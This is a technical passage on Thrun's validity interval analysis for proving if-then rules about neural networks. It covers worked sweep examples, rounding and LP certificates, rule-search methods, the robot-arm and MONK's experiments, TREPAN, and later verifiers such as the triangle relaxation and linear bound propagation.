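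In a network with several weight layers, the algorithm treats one layer at a time. A hidden unit is a successor in one set of LPs and a predecessor in the next, and only its interval passes between them. Each sweep in the runs below goes forward through all the layers and then backward through all of them. A different order can change the number of steps but not the intervals that the process approaches, as long as it keeps returning to every layer, because narrowing one interval never loosens the bound from a later LP.

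The algorithm is sound because no update excludes a real run of the network that lies inside the current intervals. The run's activations satisfy the constraints of every LP, so each LP minimum is at most the run's value for the quantity being optimized, and each maximum is at least that value. A run inside the starting intervals therefore stays inside after every update. If the intervals ever contradict each other, no real run lay inside the starting intervals.

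Intervals also never grow, because the algorithm replaces an end only with a tighter one. Thrun concludes that the process therefore converges. This is correct because a lower end that only rises and stays below some upper end must approach a limit, though reaching it may take infinitely many sweeps. A user can still stop at any time and keep the current intervals, because they contain every real run that the starting set contained.

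### Proving a rule by contradiction

Thrun checks the rule "if the input lies in the box $I$, the class is $C$" on a network with one output unit. The network puts an input in $C$ when the output activation is above a threshold $\Theta$. He gives the input units the intervals of $I$ and the output unit the interval from 0 to $\Theta$, which is the opposite of the rule's conclusion. If the algorithm then reaches a contradiction, no input in $I$ has an output of $\Theta$ or below, so every input in $I$ is in $C$ and the rule is true.

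Thrun misstates what the contradiction proves. He writes that it shows the rule "$I \to \neg C$" to be incorrect, and that the original rule therefore holds. But "$I \to \neg C$" states that all of $I$ lies outside $C$, so refuting it would establish only that at least one input in $I$ is in $C$. For example, even if some configurations of the robot arm are safe, others may be unsafe. The contradiction establishes the stronger claim that no point of $I$ lies outside $C$, which is what the original rule requires. The mistake is only in the wording, since Thrun states the aim correctly a few sentences earlier and the algorithm works correctly.

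Networks with one output unit per class need more runs. The negation of "class 3 has the highest activation" is "class 1 is at least as high as class 3, or class 2 is, or class 4 is", and so on for the other classes. A single set of linear constraints can't express that "or", but each alternative is one linear constraint, so the user checks them separately. With ten classes, the rule is proved if all nine checks end in a contradiction. When the conclusion is itself a box, as in Maire's version of the rules, each side of the box needs its own run, so three outputs need six runs.

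The difference network illustrates the whole procedure. Its output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$, and both hidden units equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. To prove that $y$ is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1, we add the constraint $y \le 0$.

The first forward phase gives both hidden units the interval from 0 to 1 and the output the interval from −0.9 to 0, since the added constraint cuts off everything above 0. In the backward phase, $y \le 0$ means that $h_1$ is at least 0.1 smaller than $h_2$. Since $h_2$ is at most 1, $h_1$ is at most 0.9, and since $h_1$ is at least 0, $h_2$ is at least 0.1. Both hidden units depend on the same input, so the limit on $h_1$ gives $x \le 0.9$ and the limit on $h_2$ gives $x \ge 0.1$. The next sweep repeats both phases from this smaller input interval.

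| Sweep | $h_1$ and $h_2$ after the forward phase | Lowest possible $y$ | $h_1$ after the backward phase | $h_2$ after the backward phase | $x$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
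| 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | contradiction | | |

In the sixth sweep the lowest possible output is 0.1, which contradicts $y \le 0$ and proves the rule. No single LP encodes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. Each sweep recovers a little of this relationship, because a bound on either unit gives a bound on $x$, which then bounds the other unit.

Craven describes this advantage over one-way methods when he writes that the algorithm will detect valid rules that Gallant's test can't confirm. The advantage is easily lost, though. If two such pairs, each with its own input, feed the same output with the same margin of 0.1, the slack is 1.9, but no unit can contribute more than 1. The first sweep then narrows none of the input or hidden-unit intervals, and the rule stays undecided although it is true.

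### Refuting a rule, and runs that end without a contradiction

The user can refute a rule by proving the opposite rule, which means giving the output unit the interval from $\Theta$ to 1 instead of 0 to $\Theta$. A contradiction then shows that every input in $I$ lies outside $C$. This works only if the rule is wrong everywhere in $I$, and most false rules are wrong in only part of it. To refute those, the user has to find a counterexample and run the network on it.

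The algorithm can help with the search, because its intervals never lose a counterexample. Take the toy robot arm, which has one joint angle $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees and a tip that dips below the table only between 40.45 and 40.55 degrees. To look for the dip with validity intervals, add the constraint that the height is at most 0, which in terms of the three hidden units means

$$h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 \ge 0.25.$$

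In the first sweep, $h_1$ is at most 49.8 and $h_3$ at most 49.2, so $h_2$ is at most 49.375. Since $h_2$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 40.5)$, $x$ is at most 89.875. The upper end of the interval drops by an eighth of a degree in this and every later sweep until it reaches 40.75 after 394 sweeps. The lower end stays at 0 until sweep 393, when $h_3$ is at most 0.2. The constraint then requires $h_1$, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 40.2)$, to be at least 0.05, so $x$ is at least 40.25. The next two sweeps raise the lower end to 40.375 and then to 40.45. After 396 sweeps the interval runs from 40.45 to 40.60. Its midpoint, 40.525, gives a height of −0.5 centimetres, which refutes the rule.

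Further sweeps bring the upper end ever closer to 40.55, so in this example the intervals close in on exactly the bad region, which does not always happen. The fixpoint, the state in which another sweep changes no interval, is a box that contains all the counterexamples if there are any. Because of the dependency problem, a non-empty fixpoint can consist entirely of combinations of values that no input produces, so the rule may still be true.

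McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre overlook this in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, where they ran the algorithm with source code from Maire. They define a contradiction as a lower bound that has exceeded its upper bound. But they also write that if the simplex routine converges, this proves the new interval consistent with the others. That is correct for a single weight layer. If the network has only one, any point that satisfies the constraints is a real input with real outputs, so the LP has found a counterexample. With hidden layers, each LP may succeed with a different set of hidden activations, and there may be no single run of the network that fits them all.

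### How many sweeps the algorithm needs

The difference network needs more sweeps as its margin gets smaller. If the output is $h_1 - h_2 + m$ for some margin $m$ between 0 and 1, each sweep moves both ends of the input interval inward by $m$. The algorithm reaches the contradiction in sweep $\lfloor 1/(2m) \rfloor + 1$, which is sweep 6 for a margin of 0.1, 51 for 0.01 and 501 for 0.001. Cutting the input into equal pieces and using plain intervals takes 11, 101 and 1,001 pieces for the same margins.

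Some networks of the same size need far fewer sweeps. Suppose the two hidden units stay the same, but the output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.01$ and the rule to prove is that $y$ is always negative. Since both hidden units equal $x$, the output is $-x - 0.01$ and the rule is true, but forward propagation gives an upper bound of 0.99. Adding the constraint $y \ge 0$ forces $h_2 \le (h_1 - 0.01)/2$, so each sweep cuts the upper end of the input interval to slightly less than half, from 1 to 0.495, then 0.2425, and so on. The contradiction comes in the seventh sweep, while the difference network with the same margin needs 51.

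Without the margin, propagation in this example never finishes. With $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ and the constraint $y \ge 0$, exact arithmetic keeps halving the upper end of the interval, from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, without reaching 0. The intervals are consistent, because the input 0 satisfies them. A practical program has to stop when the changes become small enough, which is safe for the reason given earlier.

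Maire studied convergence in general and found that the narrowing always converges in one run for a network with a single weight layer, and at an exponential average rate for multilayer networks. Exponential convergence usually means that the distance to the limit shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time, as in the halving example.

In the LP version of the algorithm, a single layer converges after one sweep because the sweep doesn't change the region of predecessor activations that the constraints allow. Narrowing a successor's interval to the smallest and largest net input in that region removes nothing from the region, and neither does narrowing each predecessor's interval to its smallest and largest value there. Every LP in the next sweep therefore has the same answer. This argument fails in a multilayer network, because narrowing intervals in one layer changes the constraints in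 another layer's LPs.

The multilayer result is about an average, so it doesn't limit the number of sweeps for a particular network. The difference network shows that this number can be arbitrarily large. Thrun reports reasonably fast convergence in all his experiments. He was more worried about the computation needed to solve each LP and to search through many candidate rules, each of which needs its own run.

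### What "provably" rests on

Thrun writes that when intervals are inconsistent, provably no run of the network can satisfy them. The proof assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. Rounding is harmless when it makes an interval slightly too wide, but when it makes one slightly too narrow, the algorithm can exclude an actual run and then accept a false rule as proven.

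This can realistically happen with logistic units. A net input of 20 gives an activation about two billionths below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. If a unit's net input lies between 20 and 21, a program that doesn't control the direction of rounding will store 1 as the lower end of its activation interval. The inverse function maps this to plus infinity, so the next set of LPs has no solution and the program reports a contradiction whatever the rule was. Rounding every lower end down and every upper end up prevents this, but makes the intervals slightly wider.

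LP solvers need separate treatment, because they make many rounded calculations internally and accept constraints as satisfied when they hold to within a small tolerance. A reported minimum can be higher than the true one, which is the dangerous direction. Fortunately there is a way to check a solver's answer without trusting the solver. Suppose that the LP is to minimise $c \cdot x$ under the constraints $Ax \le \beta$ and $a \le x \le b$. Along with the minimum, a solver can return a list $\lambda$ of multipliers, one for each row of $A$ and none of them negative. Since $\lambda \cdot (Ax - \beta)$ is never positive for an allowed $x$, adding it to $c \cdot x$ can only lower the value:

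$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; (c + A^{\top}\lambda)\cdot x - \lambda\cdot\beta \;\ge\; \min_{a \le x \le b}\,(c + A^{\top}\lambda)\cdot x \;-\; \lambda\cdot\beta.$$

The last expression is a minimum over a box, which takes a single forward step to compute. It is a valid lower bound for every choice of non-negative multipliers, including badly rounded ones. Setting all the multipliers to 0 gives the IBP bound, and the best choice gives the exact LP minimum.

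In the first sweep on the difference network, the constraint $h_1 - h_2 \le -0.1$ with a multiplier of 1 proves $h_1 \le 0.9$. If the solver returns a multiplier of 0.99 instead, the formula still proves $h_1 \le 0.901$. Only the final evaluation of the formula has to be right, and a program can do it in exact fractions or with rounding in the safe direction.

A contradiction has a certificate of the same kind. In the sixth sweep, the constraints include $-h_1 \le -0.5$, $h_2 \le 0.5$ and $h_1 - h_2 \le -0.1$. Adding them gives $0 \le -0.1$, which is impossible. The two bounds of 0.5 came from earlier sweeps and need certificates too. A complete proof therefore lists the multipliers for every narrowing step the contradiction depends on.

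Even with perfect certificates, a proof about real numbers may not apply to the program that people run. Suppose a unit adds up 100,000,000, −1, −100,000,000 and 0.5. The exact sum is −0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the terms in that order gives 0.5, because the −1 is lost to rounding, while adding the two large terms first gives −0.5. A rule that the sum is positive would therefore be false for the mathematical network but true for a program that adds the terms in the order listed. These weights are unrealistically large, but smaller rounding errors also matter when an output lies close to its threshold. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which Jia and Rinard exploited numerical error to refute claims that networks were robust.

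TorchLean is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant checks each step of a formal proof with a small core program, so users have to trust that core but not the software that found the proof. George and colleagues apply this approach to networks by letting an outside verifier compute bounds by any method and having Lean check the resulting certificate against a formal definition of the network. They describe certificates from IBP and from methods that use linear bounds instead of intervals. The multipliers for validity interval analysis would suit this approach well, since checking them takes only sums and products.

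A single definition of a network in TorchLean can work with exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so the user must state which version a theorem covers. Using a single definition also addresses a problem with exported networks. Verifiers usually work on an exported copy, and the export can change small details, such as how the network pads the edges of an image. A certificate may then be correct for the altered copy but not apply to the network in use.

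TorchLean can run a network on a graphics card through fast routines written outside Lean. George and colleagues mark these routines as explicit trust boundaries instead of counting them as verified code. A guarantee about a network run this way still depends on the routines computing what the formal definition specifies.

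## Finding rules with the algorithm, and what the experiments showed

Validity interval analysis tests rules but does not generate them, so describing a whole network also requires a search for candidate rules. Thrun outlined two such searches and tried the method on a robot arm and a set of small artificial problems. The choice of search largely determines how long the extraction takes and how readable the result is.

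### How many candidates there are

The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of features. Craven counts the rules that join conditions on $n$ true-or-false features with "and". Each rule can require a feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are $3^n$ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

A search doesn't have to test every possible rule. If the algorithm proves a rule with three conditions, every rule that adds conditions to it is also true. With 20 features, one such run settles about 129 million rules. Saito and Nakano's method and Gallant's also capped the number of conditions. With at most three conditions, 20 features give only 9,921 rules, but the search then misses any rule that needs four or more. When the features are real numbers, the ends of each interval can lie anywhere, so there is no finite list of rules to test.

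### Growing a box around one input

For real-valued inputs, Thrun worked from specific to general. The search picks an input, called a seed, and runs the network on it to find its class. The seed is a box of zero width, so the rule "every input in this box has this class" is trivially true. The search then enlarges the box slightly and keeps the larger box if validity interval analysis proves the rule for it. It stops when it can't prove the rule for any further enlargement. In Craven's illustration, the condition $x_1 = 0.5$ becomes $0.3 \le x_1 \le 0.5$ while the other variables stay fixed.

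The order of the enlargements affects the result. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1, the class consists of all points with $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and the seed is the point (0.2, 0.2). A search that first raises the upper limit on $x_1$ as far as possible reaches 0.8 and then can't raise the upper limit on $x_2$. Both lower limits can drop to 0, so the rule covers 16% of the input space. A search that alternates between the two variables stops with both upper limits at 0.5 and covers 25%.

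One seed gives one rule. To describe more of the network, the search picks another input that no earlier rule covers and starts again.

### Splitting what cannot be proved

Thrun's other search starts with the two broadest rules, that every input is in the class and that no input is. If the algorithm proves a rule, the search removes that rule and its opposite from the list of candidates. Otherwise, the search replaces the rule with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs, for example by cutting the box in two. The search ends when the list is empty.

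The toy robot arm's tip dips below the table only between 40.45 and 40.55 degrees, so neither "every angle is safe" nor "every angle is unsafe" is true. The search therefore splits the range at 45 degrees. The algorithm proves the upper half safe after 360 sweeps but can't prove the lower half safe, so the search splits the lower half at 22.5 degrees, and so on. The boxes around the dip keep shrinking, but the search never ends because repeated halving never puts a cut at exactly 40.45 or 40.55 degrees. However narrow the boxes get, the one containing 40.45 degrees includes both safe and unsafe angles.

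With true-or-false features, the search does end, because enough splitting leaves only single inputs, which the algorithm can classify exactly. According to Craven, Thrun used this kind of search for features with a limited set of values and the seed method for real-valued features, but described no search for problems with both kinds of feature.

Thrun also suggests getting candidate rules from a decision tree trained on the network's training data. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its features, so each path from the first test to a final answer is an if-then rule. Validity interval analysis can then check whether that rule holds for the network. This would keep the number of candidates small. But the tree learns from the data rather than the network, so some of its rules may not hold for the network, and a failed check doesn't provide a replacement.

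### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints. He trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to take the joint angles and predict the three coordinates of the arm's tip and the manipulator's angle to the table. Only the predicted height decides whether a configuration is SAFE or UNSAFE.

He picked random joint configurations that no rule yet covered and grew a rule from each. The table gives his average results for rules of both classes, as percentages of the volume of the five-dimensional joint-angle space.

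| Rules | Average coverage of one rule | Coverage of all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The rules overlap heavily. Ten disjoint rules of this average size would cover 98% of the space, but the first ten cover only 30%. After 10,000 rules, a covered configuration satisfies about 40 of them on average. Each seed lies outside all earlier rules, but the box grown from it can extend into them.

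Some of the individual rules are impressively general. From the seed with joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees, the search produced this rule:

$$\text{if } a_2 \le 90.5^\circ \text{ and } a_3 \le 27.3^\circ, \text{ then SAFE.}$$

Here $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the angles of the second and third joints. The box began with ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and the search removed eight of them. The remaining rule covers 17.1% of the space, and Thrun writes that he often found rules this general. The rule has no condition on the base joint, which makes physical sense because turning the base swings the arm around without raising or lowering it.

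### Why coverage slows down

The easy rules come from seeds in the middle of a class. Thrun observed that seeds close to the boundary between SAFE and UNSAFE gave much more specific rules. As the rules cover the interior, more of the remaining seeds lie near the boundary.

The two-input class $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ shows how this happens. The largest box inside it runs from 0 to 0.5 in both variables and covers half the class. The next two boxes each run from 0 to 0.75 in one variable and from 0 to 0.25 in the other. Each covers 18.75% of the input space, but the first box already covers two thirds of that. Three rules cover three quarters of the class, seven cover seven eighths, and no finite number covers all of it.

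More inputs make this much worse. If the class consists of all points whose five coordinates add up to at most 1, the largest box covers only 3.8% of it. Once the gaps along the boundary are small, halving the uncovered part takes about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs, compared with twice as many with two.

Thrun says that finitely many rules will never cover the robot arm's space completely because the boundary is highly non-linear. The example shows that even a straight boundary causes this if it is not parallel to an axis. The difficulty comes from describing a slanted or curved region with boxes.

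The algorithm itself probably adds to the number of rules. It stops enlarging a box when it can't prove the larger rule, even if that rule is true. Some of the 10,000 rules may therefore be narrower than the network requires, and Thrun's figures don't show how many.

### Two discrepancies in the paper

Thrun writes that 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the input space. If the paper's table is right, this is wrong, because the table lists only 47.8% coverage after 100 rules. Interpolating between the table's rows gives roughly 140 rules for half coverage. The error matters because 11 rules would be a short and fairly readable description of the network's behavior on half of the input space, but 140 rules would be too many to read easily.

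The text also gives the network four input units, but five is almost certainly correct. The arm has five joints, Thrun calls the configuration space five-dimensional, and the example rule started with ten limits, two for each of five inputs. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998), a doctoral thesis that reviews the method, also describes the task as having five input variables.

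Thrun also calls the network a considerably accurate model of the arm but gives no error figure, so it is unclear how far the rules hold for the arm itself.

### The MONK's problems and richer rules

Thrun also tested the method on the MONK's problems, three artificial classification tasks that *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) used to compare learning algorithms. Each example is a robot described by six attributes, including head shape, body shape and jacket colour, with 432 possible combinations. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Four rules therefore describe the class completely: one for red jackets and one for each of the three shapes that the head and body can share.

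Thrun's conference paper reports in one sentence that the method extracted compact versions of the target concepts from networks whose weights were already public. Using existing weights suited Thrun's aim of extracting rules from ordinary networks. His 1993 technical report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the details. Corbett-Clark summarises the results as satisfactory, with a small number of effective rules recovered.

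The MONK's problems, however, are an easy test of a method for proving rules, because anyone can check a rule exactly by running the network on all 432 inputs, without intervals or linear programs. The problems are also unusually well suited to rule extraction, because their creators generated the classes from short rules. Corbett-Clark makes this objection to another extraction method tested on the same problems. Still, the result shows that the search can find a short description when one exists.

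Craven reports that Thrun also showed how to check rules that require at least $m$ of $n$ conditions. A single "$m$-of-$n$" rule such as "at least five of these ten conditions" is equivalent to 252 separate rules with five conditions each. Rules about which output unit has the highest activation also reduce to linear constraints, because when two output units share an increasing transfer function, the one with the higher net input has the higher activation.

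These extensions concern checking rules, but a search still has to find them. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik criticize Thrun for not developing a search that could find concise rule sets.

### Correct rules that nobody can read

Every rule the algorithm accepts is true of the network, at least in exact arithmetic. But no one could read ten thousand of them and understand how the network decides, so they are not an explanation. They also add little for a single configuration of the arm, since running the network gives its predicted class immediately. The rules are more useful for a whole range of configurations, for instance when the joint sensors are imprecise.

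Other methods that used boxes had the same trouble. Corbett-Clark describes one by Filer and Austin, which propagated intervals forward and searched recursively for boxes that lay within one class. On a data set with two inputs and 49 examples, it needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy, while the network reached 96%. On another data set, with four inputs and 450 examples, about 2,000 rules nearly matched the network, and cutting them to about 60 reduced the accuracy by roughly 20%.

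Corbett-Clark blames the shape of the rules, calling boxes "intrinsically poor" at describing the boundaries that networks produce. His own method used regions with slanted sides, defined by the city-block distance from a typical example, which adds up the differences in each variable. He aimed for a description that was safe but possibly incomplete, and produced two rules for a heart disease data set.

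Thrun warned that a search without knowledge of the problem could take a very long time. The robot-arm network needs 38 LPs per sweep, so if growing one rule took 50 checks of five sweeps each, 10,000 rules would take 95 million LPs. These would be very small, and Thrun said he extracted rules from larger networks in reasonable time, but he gave no running times. He also wanted a more powerful rule language than if-then rules with linear conditions. More fundamentally, he wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and questioned whether every network has a compact and accurate set of rules.

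Craven judged validity interval analysis perhaps the most general of the methods he reviewed, since it requires only that the transfer functions be continuous and never decrease. He thought it scaled badly because it lacked an efficient search and its rules were often too specific.

### Asking the network instead

In 1994, Craven and Shavlik proposed treating the search for rules as a learning problem. Their method learned candidate rules from examples labelled by the network. According to Corbett-Clark, a separate routine then tested whether each candidate was valid, and Thrun's validity interval analysis could serve as that routine. The learning approach needed about a tenth as many operations as an exhaustive search, but the experiments covered only networks without hidden layers.

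Their next method, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates the network but does not prove that the two agree. Its only information about the network comes from running it on chosen inputs and recording the predicted classes. The network's size and internal structure therefore affect only how long each run takes. Craven and Shavlik note that TREPAN could be applied just as well to other opaque models, such as classifiers that compare each new case with stored examples.

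An ordinary tree learner has less data for choosing each question as the tree gets deeper, because every question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and using the network to classify them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. The questions can take the $m$-of-$n$ form, which keeps the tree small.

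TREPAN also expands the tree where this is likely to help most. For each unfinished node it estimates

$$f = \text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that handles 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it before one that handles 5% of inputs with 50% fidelity and scores 0.025. A branch ends when the samples indicate, with high confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. The user can also limit the number of questions, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15.

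TREPAN was tested on four real data sets: heart disease, promoters (a kind of DNA sequence), protein-coding regions of DNA, and votes in the US Congress. The table compares it with C4.5, a standard method that learns a decision tree directly from the training data. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of test examples.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree |
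|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein coding, C4.5's trees averaged 155 questions and TREPAN's averaged 10, though TREPAN's questions were more complicated.

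A person can read a tree with about ten questions, and it is clearly more useful than 10,000 boxes for getting a general idea of what the network has learned. But the tree can be wrong anywhere, and nothing in it shows where. On promoters, it disagreed with the network on one test example in seven. Thrun's rules leave 15.6% of the robot arm's space undescribed, but a user can tell whether a given configuration is in that part.

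The toy robot arm example shows how rules extracted without proof can miss exceptions. The arm's dip takes up about 0.1% of the range of angles, far below the 5% of exceptions that TREPAN tolerates at the end of a branch, so TREPAN would almost certainly label every angle safe. Its tree would still agree with the network on 99.9% of angles. Thrun's splitting search would not certify any box that contained part of the dip.

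## True rules the algorithm misses, and how modern verifiers recover them

Validity interval analysis leaves some true rules undecided no matter how many sweeps it runs. In his list of limitations, Thrun explained that linear programming handles each weight layer separately, which leads to an "overly careful refinement of intervals". Only intervals pass from one layer to the next, so the next layer's LPs can't account for how hidden activations vary together. Later verifiers either keep more of this information or split the problem into pieces small enough not to need it.

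### A true rule on which no interval moves

A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and four hidden ReLU units is enough to stop the algorithm completely:

$$h_1 = h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4.$$

The last two terms cancel the first two, so the network's output is always 0 and the rule "$y$ is below 0.5" holds by a margin of 0.5.

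To test the rule, we assume that $y \ge 0.5$. The first forward phase gives each hidden unit the interval from 0 to 1 and the output the interval from 0.5 to 2. The output could be as high as 2 and only has to reach 0.5, so the backward phase has 1.5 units of slack. No hidden unit can change the output by more than 1, so none of their intervals shrink. For instance, $h_1$ can be 0 if $h_2$ is 1 and the other two are 0, since $y$ is then 1. The input interval also stays at −1 to 1. The next sweep changes nothing, so the algorithm has reached its fixpoint without deciding the rule.

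The combination in that example can't occur, because if $h_2$ is 1, then $x$ is −1 and $h_4$ is also 1. The difference network has a similar relationship between its hidden units, which the sweeps recover gradually from a first bound on either unit. In the cancelling network, this process never starts because there is no first bound.

### One linear program for all the layers

Thrun suggested replacing linear programming with a non-linear method that considers several weight layers at once, which could prove more rules. But he warned that efficient methods of this kind might find rules that don't describe the network accurately. Many non-linear methods improve a solution in small steps and can stop at a local minimum. If a program used that value as the global minimum, it could accept a false rule.

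Rüdiger Ehlers found a way to cover all the layers and stay linear, which he used in his 2017 verifier Planet. Consider a ReLU unit whose net input $z$ can be anything from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. Researchers call such a unit unstable, because it may be on or off. Its activation $h$ follows a bent line, which is flat up to $z = 0$ and then rises. The smallest region with straight sides and no dents that contains this line is a triangle, with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Three linear constraints describe it:

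$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

This is the triangle relaxation. Stable units don't need it, because a unit whose net input is never negative is always on ($h = z$), and one whose net input is never positive is always off ($h = 0$). Once a triangle replaces each unstable unit, linear constraints describe the whole network, and a single LP can bound the output using all the layers together. The bounds are sound because every real run of the network satisfies the constraints.

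Given the same starting intervals, this joint LP never gives a looser bound than Thrun's single-layer LP, because it contains every constraint in that LP, plus the triangles and the constraints from all the other layers. The single-layer LP therefore allows any activations that the joint LP allows, and the minimum over a subset can't be lower than the minimum over the full set.

The joint LP can be much tighter. In the difference network, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so both hidden units are always on. The joint LP contains $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x$ and gives the exact output, 0.1. It also proves the rule for the version with two pairs of hidden units, each with its own input, where the sweeps stop making progress.

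For the cancelling network, the joint LP lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1, which is still not enough for the proof. Each hidden unit's net input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper sides of the triangles allow $h_1$ up to $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ up to $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1 for every $x$. The lower sides require $h_3 + h_4$ to be at least $|x|$. The LP's upper bound on $y$ is therefore $1 - |x|$, which reaches 1 at $x = 0$. There, the LP solution has $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$ and $h_3 = h_4 = 0$, although all four are 0 in the real network. Adding the assumption $y \ge 0.5$ to the LP would confine $x$ to between −0.5 and 0.5, and two more rounds with new, smaller triangles would finish the proof.

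A single joint LP can also fail where repeated sweeps succeed. Suppose the input of the difference network ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The output is still always 0.1, but both hidden units are now unstable. At $x = 0$ the triangles allow $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so the joint LP gives a lower bound of −0.4 and can't prove that $y$ is positive. Thrun's sweeps can still prove it by assuming $y \le 0$ and deriving a contradiction. The first backward phase requires $h_2$ to be at least 0.1. A positive ReLU output equals its input, so $x$ is also at least 0.1. The bound $h_1 \le 0.9$ gives $x \le 0.9$. From there the run is the same as for the original range and reaches the contradiction in the sixth sweep.

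The sweeps do better here only because they keep updating the intervals. If a verifier used joint LPs to update every interval in every sweep, its intervals would never be wider than Thrun's, since shrinking an interval produces a triangle inside the old one. This would take a lot of computation, because each joint LP has variables for the whole network instead of one layer, and updating every interval takes two such LPs per unit.

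### Linear bounds instead of linear programs

Linear bound propagation achieves much of the joint LP's precision without an LP solver. The best-known versions are CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). Both bound each unit's activation above and below by linear functions of its net input, then substitute these functions backward through the network until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs.

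Take a lower bound on an output $y = \sum_j c_j h_j + d$, where the $h_j$ are the activations of the last hidden layer. Let unit $j$ be unstable, with its net input $z_j$ between $l_j$ and $u_j$, and write $s_j = u_j/(u_j - l_j)$ for the slope of the triangle's upper side. Then

$$\alpha_j z_j \;\le\; h_j \;\le\; s_j\,(z_j - l_j)$$

for any slope $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. To keep the bound valid, the method uses the lower line where $c_j$ is positive and the upper line where it is negative:

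$$y \;\ge\; \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j \alpha_j z_j \;+ \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j s_j\,(z_j - l_j) \;+\; d.$$

Each net input is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, $z_j = \sum_k w_{jk} x_k + \theta_j$. Putting this in and collecting the terms gives

$$y \;\ge\; \sum_k \Bigl(\sum_j \tilde c_j w_{jk}\Bigr) x_k + \sum_j \tilde c_j \theta_j - \sum_{c_j<0} c_j s_j l_j + d,$$

where $\tilde c_j$ is $c_j \alpha_j$ for positive $c_j$ and $c_j s_j$ for negative $c_j$. Units that are always on keep their coefficient $c_j$, and units that are always off drop out. The result has the same form as the original expression, one layer further back, so the same step works again. At the inputs, the minimum over the box comes from taking the lower end of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end of each input with a negative one. An upper bound works the same way with the two lines swapped.

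The method improves on IBP by adding up each input's coefficients before using the ends of the input intervals, which it does only once, at the last step. This lets opposite effects of the same input cancel. In the difference network with $x$ from 0 to 1, both hidden units are on and the substitution gives $y = x - x + 0.1 = 0.1$. This proves the rule in a single pass, while the sweeps need six rounds.

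On the cancelling network, the substitution gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} - \alpha_3 x + \alpha_4 x \;=\; 1 + (\alpha_4 - \alpha_3)\,x.$$

Making the two slopes equal gives an upper bound of 1, the same as the joint LP. No choice of slopes can do better, because each line comes from the triangle's constraints, so the resulting linear bound holds at every point the joint LP allows, including the one where $y$ is 1.

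The slopes matter more for the difference network on the wider range from −1 to 1. There the lower bound is

$$y \;\ge\; \bigl(\alpha_1 - \tfrac12\bigr)\,x - 0.4.$$

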